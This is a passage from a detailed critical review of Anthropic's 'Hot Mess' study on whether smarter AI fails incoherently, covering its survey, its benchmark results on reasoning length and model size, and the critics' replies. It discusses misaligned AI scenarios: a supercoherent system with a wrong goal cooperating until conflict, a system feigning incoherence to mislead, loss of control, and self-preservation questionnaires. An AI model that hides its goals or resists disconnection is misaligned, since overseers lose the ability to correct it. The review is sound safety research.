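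Another commenter suspected that the result for organizations came from how they got onto the list. People asked to list organizations will mostly think of prominent ones, and an organization may become prominent by being either intelligent or coherent. Suppose half of all organizations are intelligent, half are coherent, and the two traits are unrelated. If those with neither trait stay obscure and are left off the list, half of the intelligent organizations on it would be coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones. The list would then show a negative relation between intelligence and coherence that doesn't exist among organizations in general.

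The commenter didn't think this explained the rankings of animals and plants. But it might apply to the other lists, since Sohl-Dickstein had explicitly asked for well-known people and well-known AI models.

### What the raters may have judged

Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that a negative relation between the two sets of ratings may also come from how people judge. Observers may call behavior incoherent when they merely fail to understand it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain less of what it does because it is smarter.

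Commenters on LessWrong added that very simple behavior is easy to mistake for the pursuit of a goal. Sohl-Dickstein's diagram of intelligence and coherence used a thermostat as its example of a coherent but unintelligent machine. A thermostat seems to pursue a certain temperature, but only in the environment its designers had in mind. One commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree wouldn't pull the lever even if it needed water. People may judge the tree more coherent than a rat because a simple description covers nearly everything it does, though the rat is probably much better at getting what it needs in an unfamiliar place.

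Greater ability also makes some failures look worse. If a person runs the heater on a cold day with the window open, it looks like self-sabotage, because the person could have closed the window. A thermostat that does the same keeps the house no warmer, but observers attribute its failure to a lack of ability rather than to disorder.

The wording of the coherence question made these problems worse. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a commenter objected that the question conflated at least two ideas. A "single fixed utility function" suggests one specific, well-defined goal, and by that measure a thermostat is clearly more coherent than a large company. "Self-undermining behavior" suggests that parts of an agent work against each other. The commenter's example was a person who keeps making and abandoning the same kind of commitment without learning from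 it.

An agent can be incoherent in one of these ways and not the other. Someone with a career, a family and several unrelated hobbies is hard to describe as maximizing one thing, but may manage all of them without conflict. If intelligent agents can pursue more varied goals, raters thinking of a single goal will rate them as less coherent even when their goals don't interfere with each other. That wouldn't be very surprising, and we could infer little from it about how dangerous such agents are. A finding that intelligence makes agents undermine themselves would be much more interesting, but the survey can't isolate that effect, because each rater gave one ranking in answer to all three phrasings.

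The raters may still have noticed a real pattern. Another participant in the same discussion thought most of their judgments were probably right, and agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Coherence here means that an agent's parts fit together well, and growth can easily reduce it. For example, a student who crams a textbook can solve new problems, but the new knowledge may connect poorly with everything else the student knows.

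### Power and coherence

Even if smarter agents really are less coherent, they may be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein gave a rough formula for this:

$$\text{effective capability}\approx\text{total capability}\times\text{fraction applied coherently}$$

If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, the agent's effective capability grows fivefold. Coherence would have to fall tenfold to cancel the gain. The survey contains only rankings, which don't show how much more capable or less coherent one entity is than another, so it can't settle which effect is larger. Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could find out by measuring effective capability directly.

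Critics considered this more than a caveat. One proposed replacing "intelligence" with intelligence multiplied by coherence in the usual arguments about AI risk, and thought the arguments would survive. Developers train systems to get things done, which requires both, and a system that lacks coherence will struggle to compete with one that has it. Another commenter pointed out that people may be vastly less coherent than amoebas but kill them in huge numbers whenever they clean a sink, often without giving it a thought. Kraus similarly argued that Congress, though a hot mess, would probably still take steps to protect and extend its power if it were able to do almost anything.

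The amoeba comparison counts against Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion that people should worry less about existential risk from misaligned AI, but it doesn't refute his narrower claim about how AI will fail. He expected the risks of incoherent AI to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation. According to Kraus, he later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible danger.

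Sohl-Dickstein also expected an incoherent AI to give more warning. A supercoherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests, whereas an incoherent one would misbehave visibly at every stage of development. Kraus replied that a clever enough supercoherent system could pretend to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the trend might reverse if very intelligent systems used their intelligence to become more coherent. He suggested watching for this, because a joint rise in intelligence and coherence would be a sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment.

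### From the survey to the 2026 study

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and described its results as "suggestive rather than definitive". He wanted a larger and more varied group of raters, clearer definitions, and hypotheses registered in advance. He also suggested testing different wordings of the coherence question and replacing the long sorting task with simple choices, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter.

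He thought measurements would be even better than opinions. A model's size or the computing power used to train it could stand in for intelligence. Researchers could measure a model's coherence by checking how much its performance changes with small changes in the task or in a random seed, and an organization's by estimating the share of its money or staff time that goes to things unrelated to its mission. He thought finding good measures of coherence would be a major research contribution in its own right.

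The 2026 study follows the suggestion for models by repeating tasks and comparing the results, and it also reuses the old survey. Hägele and colleagues reversed the coherence ranks to rank incoherence, and included them with the model experiments as evidence about intelligence. They report 15 subjects, but 15 is the number of roles. Anthropic's blog post calls the raters "experts", but their knowledge of brains and AI models did not make them experts on the coherence of governments or oak trees.

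The revised paper has a more serious labeling problem. According to a caption, the raters judged smarter entities to have higher "error-incoherence", but they did not assess this. They never compared repeated attempts at a task, and they had no correct answers from which to measure the errors of an entity such as an oak tree. The mismatch probably arose after publication, when the researchers replaced "incoherence", which was at least a fair description of what the raters had ranked, with the narrower term.

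RobertM called presenting the survey as a separate line of evidence "unserious". That is harsh on a pilot whose author was open about its limits, but the survey can't corroborate the measurements in the rest of the paper, because a rater might well rank a model near the top for coherence even though its few mistakes are scattered and its error-incoherence is therefore high.

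## Benchmark measurements: longer reasoning

Apart from the survey of people's opinions of models, most of the study's evidence comes from models' attempts at tasks. The study's firmest result is that errors become less consistent as models reason or act for longer. In his reply to critics, Sohl-Dickstein called this relationship "extremely robust" but described the results on model size as complex. However, long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways, especially difficulty, so the correlation could have several causes.

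### Tasks, models and attempts

Hägele and colleagues took four existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and had models attempt each task at least thirty times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task | Measure of length | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 10 sets of examples × 3 | Tokens | The option in the answer key |
| MMLU | 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject | 10 sets of examples × 3 | Tokens | The option in the answer key |
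| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems | 30 | Actions | Code that passes the unit tests |
| Model-Written Evals | Questionnaires about AI risk | 30 | Tokens | The option labeled as safe |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model works as an agent, alternating between reasoning and typing commands. It gets a description of a software problem, and its only tool is a command line. Each task has unit tests that fail until the agent fixes the problem, as well as tests that pass from the start and must keep passing.

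Model-Written Evals is a collection of questions that Ethan Perez, one of the study's authors, released with colleagues in 2023. The study used the part that asks a model about its own inclinations, such as whether it wants to preserve itself or would accept a change to its training objective. Language models wrote much of the collection, but the researchers used only questions written by people, to ensure quality. The answers are self-reports, so they don't show what a model would actually do.

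The researchers tested the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on GPQA, the coding tasks and the questionnaires. They tested the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), on the two exams. All are reasoning models from the first half of 2025. On the exams, the researchers counted every token a model generated, since the answer is only a letter or a few numbers. On the coding tasks, counting tokens instead of actions gave similar trends, although the test software let Sonnet 4 reason only before its first action.

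The researchers judged thirty attempts per question to be enough after a check with o3-mini on GPQA. They collected a hundred attempts per question, then repeatedly drew random samples of different sizes and measured how the estimates of bias and variance changed. The averages over the whole exam settled at around thirty attempts. Estimates for single questions did not necessarily settle, because more attempts keep producing rare answers. Thirty attempts are therefore enough to compare large groups of questions, but the value for any one question is much less certain.

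### Questions sorted by length

For each model, the researchers averaged the reasoning length over all attempts at a question. They then sorted the questions by this average, divided them into groups of equal size, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on the exams and the coding tasks.

On GPQA, error-incoherence rose more steeply with reasoning length in some model families than in others. Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, even though the larger ones got more questions right. In a statistical model fitted to the Qwen3 results, length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

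On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less steeply. o3-mini did badly overall but, unusually, was more likely to solve tasks on which it took more actions. For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so part of o3-mini's steep rise may come from passing tests that it would otherwise always fail. The limits of 250 messages and one hour also complicate the results, since a task on which an agent only sometimes reaches a limit adds variance, even if its reasoning is equally orderly each time.

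The evidence from the questionnaires is weaker than the blog post suggests. Hägele and colleagues write there that the result holds "across all tasks and models", but the paper's charts of the multiple-choice questionnaires leave out question sets with no noticeable trend. The charted sets all show error-incoherence growing with reasoning length, though some are noisy. No set showed a noticeable fall, which is still informative, but the charts don't show how many sets had no noticeable trend.

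For the open-ended versions of the questionnaires, the researchers measured only the spread of a model's final answers, leaving out the reasoning. This spread grew with average reasoning length, with a few exceptions. Two replies can add to the spread without contradicting each other, by taking the same position but emphasizing different points. A question that requires a lot of thought probably offers more points to emphasize.

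The paper illustrates inconsistency with a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it is weak evidence of how common such switching is. A model that firmly wanted to keep running, or firmly accepted being switched off, would presumably pick the same option each time. Sonnet 4 apparently had neither attitude, though it had to pick a letter and couldn't answer that it was undecided.

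Milder inconsistency was common. On a large portion of GPQA questions, models changed their answer at least once, though this measure counts even a single different answer in thirty attempts.

### Length and difficulty

Sorting questions by reasoning length also roughly sorts them by difficulty. On GPQA, both the commercial models and Qwen3 were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is "perhaps unsurprising" that mistakes on harder tasks are less consistent, but they still consider this important to have measured.

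The difficulty that matters here is difficulty for the models, which differs somewhat from difficulty for people. GPQA comes with human difficulty ratings, but the models reasoned for about the same length on average in the three categories rated hardest. Their reasoning lengths matched each other much better than they matched the ratings. Questions that took one model a long time tended to take the others a long time too, even when different companies had made the models.

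Other research also finds that length indicates difficulty more reliably on some tasks than others. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well length identifies wrong answers from eight open-weight models. He measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 in open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice exams, including a subset of GPQA.

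Models may also reason longer when a question is more debatable. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 reasoned longer about items on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50. Reasoning length was less closely related to the time people took to answer, with a correlation of at most 0.25 for any model. If models reason longest about questions on which people disagree, one would expect their own answers to those questions to vary too.

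### Splitting the attempts at each question

To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half at the median reasoning length. Then they pooled each set of halves across questions and calculated accuracy and error-incoherence for the shorter and longer groups. They did the same for SWE-bench, using the number of actions as the measure of length.

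Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer attempts. This held for the commercial models and Qwen3 on GPQA, and for the coding tasks. The researchers call the longer attempts "natural overthinking" because nobody had told the model to reason for longer.

Both halves contain the same questions, so the difference between them can't be due to the longer group having harder questions. Small samples don't explain it either. With only about fifteen attempts per question in each half, the estimated variance is somewhat too low, but about equally so in both.

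However, similar overall accuracy does not rule out other explanations. The researchers held the questions constant, and average accuracy was about the same, but the model's chance of success on a given question may still have changed with length. Suppose a model always fails one unit test and always passes another on short attempts, but fails each of them half the time on long attempts. The overall failure rate is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones. With pass-or-fail scores, the shorter and longer halves of the attempts can have the same total error but different error-incoherence only if the longer attempts do better on some tests and worse on others.

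A small change in accuracy can greatly change error-incoherence. For example, an exam might have 80 easy questions and 20 on which a model always gives the same wrong answer. If the model makes no mistakes on the easy questions in short attempts, its accuracy is 80% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets 5% of the easy questions wrong in long attempts, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its error-incoherence rises to about 0.17 under KL.

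*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) examined how accuracy varies with reasoning length within a question. On easy questions, accuracy was high at nearly every length but dropped slightly when an attempt was unusually long. On questions the models could partly solve, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and lower for much shorter or longer attempts. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. Splitting attempts by length near the middle could therefore produce two halves with similar accuracy, even though length matters a good deal on some questions.

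### What a long attempt indicates

The split shows that long attempts have less consistent errors, but not that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer on an attempt because it is already having difficulty.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports this reading. In ordinary samples from a small Qwen3 model, longer attempts were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.252. Among attempts that followed the same plan but differed in wordiness, the correlation was about zero. The experiment measured accuracy rather than consistency, but it suggests that length is often a symptom of a difficult attempt. If so, making the model write less would not necessarily make its errors more consistent.

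The explanation may not fit every model equally well. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it might solve a problem efficiently on one attempt and struggle at length on the next. The length of Qwen3's reasoning was more fixed and largely unrelated to how easily it found the answer. If so, grouping Qwen3's attempts by length should make little difference to error-incoherence, yet Hägele and colleagues found a clear difference. The two results may be compatible, because the evidence that Qwen3's reasoning was stable came only from correct attempts, while error-incoherence depends on the wrong ones.

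A critic on LessWrong accepted the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers but suggested that the questions might cause it. Short plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while longer reasoning can justify more. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model was reasoning, and the experiment would reveal little about the models. The critic thought the experiments couldn't distinguish this explanation from one about the models themselves.

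The critic's explanation seems right but incomplete. It fits the finding that different models tend to take long on the same questions, although that finding concerns differences between questions rather than between attempts at one question. The errors also depend on the model, because a plausible argument for a wrong option leads to a wrong answer only if the model accepts it, and a better reasoner would reject more of these arguments.

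The objection also weakens explanations of why models fail more than it weakens predictions of how they will fail. If long tasks usually leave more room for different mistakes, future models may well make inconsistent errors on them. But those errors wouldn't show that the models lack stable goals.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations add up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, but they say they did not investigate this mechanism in experiments or theory. The explanation is plausible, especially for agents whose early actions change what they can do later.

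### Whether the result is trivial

On GPQA, bias and variance both increased with reasoning length under all three scoring methods. Variance increased faster, so its share of the error rose. Imran, the LessWrong commenter who called the finding trivially obvious because harder tasks bring more mistakes, saw no reason for consistent misalignment to increase with difficulty. But bias includes repeated mistakes of any kind, not just misalignment.

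With letter answers and KL, lower accuracy tends to reduce the ratio, because the ratio falls once a model's most common answer is wrong. Graham and colleagues' complaint that the ratio tends to rise as accuracy improves therefore can't explain the exam results on length, where accuracy falls. For the ratio to rise anyway, the model's answers must become scattered enough to outweigh this effect.

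The commercial models could give a probability for each option, so a model that was unsure about a hard question could have reported the same uncertainty on every attempt. That would have counted as bias and lowered the ratio. The ratio rose instead, which means the probabilities differed more between attempts. Long reasoning may have led the model to favor one option on one attempt and another on the next.

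Imran's argument would work in one case, when consistent error stays fixed while occasional mistakes become more common, so that variance makes up a larger share of the error. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3 questions in every 100, whatever their difficulty, and the model always answers those 3 correctly. The study would count them as consistent errors. If the model also makes occasional mistakes on 1% of its attempts at the other questions, variance accounts for about a quarter of its measured error under KL. If harder questions raise that rate to 20%, the share rises to about 87%. This can't be the whole explanation on GPQA, since bias also increased with length, but it could account for part of the rise, particularly among the shortest and easiest questions.

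### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

Althoubi found that Qwen3 models made more consistent errors with their reasoning mode on than with it off, so the length result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model's errors inconsistent. He used models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, asked each question eight times, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Because the same model can run in either mode, differences in training can't explain the results.

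| Exam and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, 8 billion parameters | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8 billion parameters | 0.601 | 0.748 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32 billion parameters | 0.590 | 0.771 |

GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA, and MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with ten options per question. With reasoning on, wrong answers also matched each other more often in all six comparisons on mathematics problems. The uncertainty in each comparison was large, but all ten differences were in the same direction. This was still true of the nine comparisons that remained when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode and dropped one comparison with too few such problems.

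*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports a related pattern on questions where the majority vote across a model's answers was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option more than they would under random guessing, and the clustering was stronger in reasoning-oriented models. This evidence is weaker because it compares different models and includes only questions that the majority vote got wrong.

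These findings are compatible with the length result. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning. Turning on reasoning may lead a model to the same wrong answer more often, even if its unusually long attempts are less consistent than its short ones. The measures also differ. Althoubi compared only wrong answers with each other, whereas error-incoherence also depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right nine times in ten and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, its wrong answers are perfectly consistent, but its error-incoherence is nearly the highest possible.

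### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the length measurement on models from 2026. Graham and colleagues tested several of them for contradictions, but mostly with reasoning turned off. Other recent work shows that newer models still reason longest on hard problems and that their results still vary between attempts, which are two conditions behind the result.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on decisions that arise partway through long tasks. Both models wrote the most reasoning about decisions that depended on the most later work, and they also got those decisions wrong most often. So reasoning length and difficulty remain hard to separate in these models.

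In *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in three runs with the same agent software. The overall score barely changed, but results on individual tasks varied substantially. Attempts averaged 63 minutes, slightly more than the one-hour limit in the "Hot Mess" study's coding experiments.

*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, allows a rough calculation of error-incoherence itself. A GPT agent and a Claude agent each tried 20 problems three times. GPT solved 11, 13 and 13 of them, and Claude solved 9, 8 and 12, so together they failed on 45% of their attempts. The variance between attempts at the same problem averaged 0.125, though the random noise in the problems also changed between attempts and may have added to this. Dividing 0.125 by 0.45 gives an error-incoherence of about 0.28, so an agent that failed a problem had roughly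 a 72% chance of failing it again. Most of the error was therefore consistent, even though the tasks were difficult for leading agents. The result doesn't test whether error-incoherence rises with longer reasoning.

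## Benchmark measurements: larger models

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by comparing different models on the same questions, whereas they studied reasoning length by comparing questions or attempts within a single model. They measured size by the number of parameters, which they called an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". On easy exam questions, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were about as consistent or less consistent, and the trend was noisy.

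### Separate slopes for bias and variance

The main comparison uses Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all answering the same MMLU and GPQA questions with reasoning turned on. The models share an architecture, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between models from different companies.

The researchers sorted the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them on average, then divided them into five equal groups (1,140 questions each for MMLU). They treated the groups as levels of difficulty because models reason longer about harder questions.

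A language model's error often falls as a power of its size, which means that a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the error by the same factor wherever it starts. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. Hägele and colleagues fitted one to bias and another to variance in each group of questions. With $N$ for the number of parameters,

$$\text{bias}^2\approx B\,N^{-\beta},\qquad \text{variance}\approx V\,N^{-\nu}$$

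On a chart with logarithmic axes, both are straight lines, and $\beta$ and $\nu$ are their downward slopes. Dividing variance by total error gives

$$\text{error-incoherence}\approx\frac{1}{1+\frac{B}{V}\,N^{\,\nu-\beta}}$$

Whether error-incoherence rises or falls with model size depends only on whether bias or variance falls faster. If bias falls faster, error-incoherence rises, even though both kinds of error are shrinking.

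Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in model size halves squared bias on both easy and hard questions, but cuts variance by three quarters on easy questions and by only a fifth on hard ones.

| Questions and model size | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Hard, 10 billion | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
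| Hard, 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Easy, 1 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Easy, 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.14 |
| Easy, 100 billion | 0.075 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.08 |

On the hard questions, the largest model in this example has about a third less variance than the smallest, but its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias is three quarters lower.

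### Results for Qwen3

The Qwen3 results on MMLU look roughly like this example. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every difficulty group, but variance fell much more slowly on harder questions, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence therefore dropped on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers found the same pattern on GPQA.

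They also report that performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. This is consistent with the shallow variance slope if "fastest" refers to points of accuracy, because the slopes describe proportional change. In the example above, error falls by more on the hard questions than on the easy ones (0.74 compared with 0.32), but by a smaller proportion (62% compared with 80%).

If these power laws held indefinitely, error-incoherence on the hardest questions would approach 1, and nearly all of an enormous model's remaining error would come from inconsistency. One family of models is limited evidence for that extrapolation. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters, so the model sizes compared differ by a factor of 53 at most.

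A power law may also be the wrong shape for variance on hard questions. A model far too weak for a question might choose the same wrong option every time. A stronger model might be right half the time, and an even stronger one every time. Variance would then rise from zero and fall back to zero as models improved. Hägele and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which variance rose with model size and then fell, although that variance came from retraining the models. The shallow slope on the hardest questions may therefore describe models that are partway to solving them, and it need not continue once models solve most of them.

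On easy questions, larger models make fewer occasional slips, so more of their remaining errors are ones they make every time. Some of these may be real misconceptions, but others may come from mistakes in the answer key, which count as consistent errors however good the model is. As occasional slips become rarer, these mistakes make up a larger share of the measured error, so they could explain part of the fall in incoherence on easy questions.

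### The choice of reference model

Grouping the questions by the largest model's reasoning lengths may also exaggerate the pattern. Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, and this relationship should be strongest when the lengths come from the same model as the errors. The grouping uses the 32-billion-parameter model's own lengths, so that model's error-incoherence should be especially low in the easiest group and especially high in the hardest. These lengths only approximately match those of a smaller model, so its error-incoherence should differ less between groups.

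Suppose two models have the same overall relationship between length and error-incoherence, with error-incoherence rising from 0.2 on each model's easiest questions to 0.6 on its hardest. If questions are grouped by the larger model's lengths, the larger model will keep the full range, while the smaller one might run only from 0.25 to 0.55. A chart of error-incoherence by model size would then show a fall on easy questions and a rise on hard ones, even though size had no effect.

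This distortion may be small, because the reasoning lengths of different Qwen3 models are correlated. But the trend on the hardest questions is also weak, so even a small distortion matters. Repeating the analysis with groups based on the smallest model's lengths would show how much of the pattern depends on this choice.

### Gemma 3 and Llama 3

The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence rose with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size in all three families.

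These two families are less suitable for the comparison than Qwen3. They aren't reasoning models, so the researchers had to prompt them to write out their working. On GPQA, this often failed when the prompt included example questions, because the examples gave answers without reasoning and the models copied that style. The researchers therefore left the examples out, which probably gave the models a fairer chance but also removed one source of variance, since the attempts no longer differed in their examples. So the GPQA trends for Qwen3 and for the other two families measure slightly different things.

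Qwen3 has a complication of its own. Reasoning seems to help its larger models more than its smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues compared accuracy on GPQA across three versions of each model: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and the reasoning version. Accuracy rose noticeably faster with size in the reasoning version. A comparison of Qwen3 models therefore mixes the effect of a larger network with the effect of more useful reasoning. (The researchers scored the other two versions from the probabilities they gave each option, without letting them write anything, so the benefit could come from reasoning training, from the chance to write, or from both.)

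### Size compared with reasoning length

Hägele and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of error-incoherence from the logarithms of model size and reasoning length. On both exams, length had a much stronger effect than size. Larger Qwen3 models did not reason for significantly longer or shorter than smaller ones, so size wasn't affecting error-incoherence indirectly by changing reasoning length.

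That supports the view that size matters less than the kind of question, but the comparison favors length in two ways. First, long reasoning is a sign of a hard question, so the regression compares the influence of size with the combined influence of length and difficulty. Second, a simple regression gives size a single coefficient for all questions. If error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions and rises on hard ones, the two trends partly cancel, and size appears to matter less than it does within either group.

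### The dispute over the results

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the researchers had emphasized the few results in which larger models did worse. RobertM considered the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" technically true, but wrote that the overall results were mixed and tended to show larger models being less incoherent. RobertM accepted three main exceptions: the small models the researchers trained themselves, Gemma 3 on MMLU, and Gemma 3 on GPQA. Even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise to RobertM.

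If every group of questions counts equally, RobertM is right about the overall results, because error-incoherence falls or stays level in most groups as models grow. Hägele and colleagues don't dispute this for easier questions, but they care most about the hardest group because they want to know how future models will fail on difficult tasks.

RobertM's remark about noise has some support in the paper, which uses the same word for the hardest MMLU questions. Still, the researchers describe error-incoherence as tending upward on the hardest questions in five of the six combinations of exam and model family, although for Qwen3 on MMLU they also describe it as level or rising. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, five or more rises would occur about 11% of the time. The six results also aren't independent, since they share exams and models. The charts are therefore only weak evidence of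 a real rise on the hardest questions.

RobertM conceded that the claim about larger models was technically true, but went too far in calling it "basically false". The original blog post said that making models larger "doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems". The paper's evidence supports this sentence if "incoherence" is used in the study's technical sense, because larger models did not reliably have lower error-incoherence on the hardest questions. RobertM therefore also went too far in saying that the evidence contradicted it.

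In the current blog post, Hägele and colleagues have dropped the words "on hard problems". The broader sentence is still defensible because of the word "reliably", but readers can no longer tell from it that errors became more consistent on easy problems. The post's heading for this finding describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, which fits the charts well. The caption below it begins by describing larger and more intelligent systems as "often" more incoherent in their errors, which fits less well. The paper similarly uses "sometimes" in the text but "often" in the heading of the summary figure.

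Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper by pointing to that figure. He wrote that two of its three panels show a "robust positive correlation" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and only one shows a mixed relationship. He added that the overall balance is hard to judge because it depends on how much weight each experiment gets.

His count is accurate, but the two panels with a clear rise do little to answer RobertM about existing language models. One shows the 2023 survey, in which people ranked entities by impression, without measuring errors. The other shows the small models trained to imitate an optimizer. Of the three, only the mixed panel, which shows Qwen3 on MMLU, measures the errors of existing language models.

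The evidence better supports Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion that increasing intelligence "does not consistently reduce" the incoherence of errors on fixed tasks. A flat trend on the hardest questions is enough to support it, even if the upward slopes are noise. But it means only that larger models can't be relied on to make more consistent errors, which is a weaker claim than that their errors become less consistent as they grow.

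The commercial models provide little evidence for either side because their developers don't publish their sizes. RobertM mentioned that on the safety questionnaires' survival instinct questions, Claude Opus 4 had higher error-incoherence than Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model of the same generation. This result suggests that more capable models make less consistent errors. David Johnston, the reader who had challenged RobertM's first version, saw no clear pattern across the commercial models. Sonnet 4 had lower error-incoherence than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and higher on others.

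### Other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues later used the same three open-weight families to compare the study's ratio with four common measures of inconsistency. They began with the hardest fifth of MMLU, measuring difficulty as the original researchers had, by the length of the largest model's reasoning in each family.

To illustrate their four alternatives, suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the right answer A six times, B three times and C once.

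| Measure | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | How widely the answers spread over the options, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ | 0.90 |
| Self-disagreement | How often two attempts give different answers | 0.60 (27 of 45 pairs) |
| Flip rate | How often an attempt differs from the most common answer | 0.40 |
| Lapse rate | How often the model misses a question it usually gets right | 0.40 |

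Here $p_k$ is the share of attempts that give option $k$, and entropy is zero when every attempt gives the same answer. Entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate don't use the answer key, so they would stay the same if B were the right answer. The question would then no longer count toward the lapse rate, because the model would usually get it wrong. The study's KL ratio for the example as given is about 1, since the most common answer is right.

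The study's ratio was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All four alternatives to this ratio were lower for the largest model in every family, including Llama 3. Graham and colleagues found the same decrease on GPQA, both on the whole exam and on its hardest fifth.

This is strong evidence that the larger models in these families gave more stable answers. Choosing questions on which the largest model reasons longest should, if anything, make that model look unusually inconsistent, but it was still more consistent than the smaller ones. The fall in the lapse rate is especially relevant to the picture of AI failures as industrial accidents, because it means larger models less often failed at something they could usually do.

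A separate experiment with Qwen3 found a similar pattern. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six model sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets and varied the wording of each question. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less often between paraphrases. Long reasoning also improved both accuracy and consistency, although considerable instability remained. Varying the wording is useful because users are more likely to rephrase a question than to ask it thirty times in the same words.

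None of these results contradicts the measurements in the "Hot Mess" study. For one-letter answers, the study's ratio is roughly the flip rate divided by the error rate, so it can rise while the flip rate falls. Hägele and colleagues had already reported that variance falls as models grow, which for these answers is nearly the same as the flip rate falling. They claim that on the hardest questions, total error falls faster than variance.

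Graham and colleagues describe the study as claiming that "coherence degrades with model size". This is stronger than any claim in the study's abstract, where the effect of size depends on the experiment. If coherence means giving stable answers, their results refute the stronger claim for these models and exams, but they don't refute the narrower claim about the make-up of errors.

The ratio rises when a larger model mostly eliminates repeated mistakes and falls when it mostly eliminates occasional ones. Graham and colleagues argue that rising accuracy alone pushes the ratio up. This could explain the rise on hard questions, where many of the models' usual answers change from wrong to right as they grow, but it doesn't explain why the ratio falls on easy questions, where accuracy also improves.

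The alternatives have the opposite weakness. Each question has only one right answer, so a model that is nearly always right must give the same answer nearly every time. A model's flip rate can't exceed its error rate, because the right answer can't be more common than the most common answer. A low error rate also limits entropy and self-disagreement, even though neither uses the answer key. Their fall with size may therefore be mostly due to larger models knowing more.

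Comparing wrong answers only with other wrong answers avoids much of this problem. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, for models including Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The probability of a match was slightly lower for the larger Qwen3 model on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, except on MMLU-Pro with reasoning on, where it was slightly higher. The two sizes differed by at most 0.041, while turning reasoning on raised the probability by at least 0.12. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a fourfold increase in size made little difference to how often these models repeated the same mistake.

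## An experiment with models trained to imitate an optimizer

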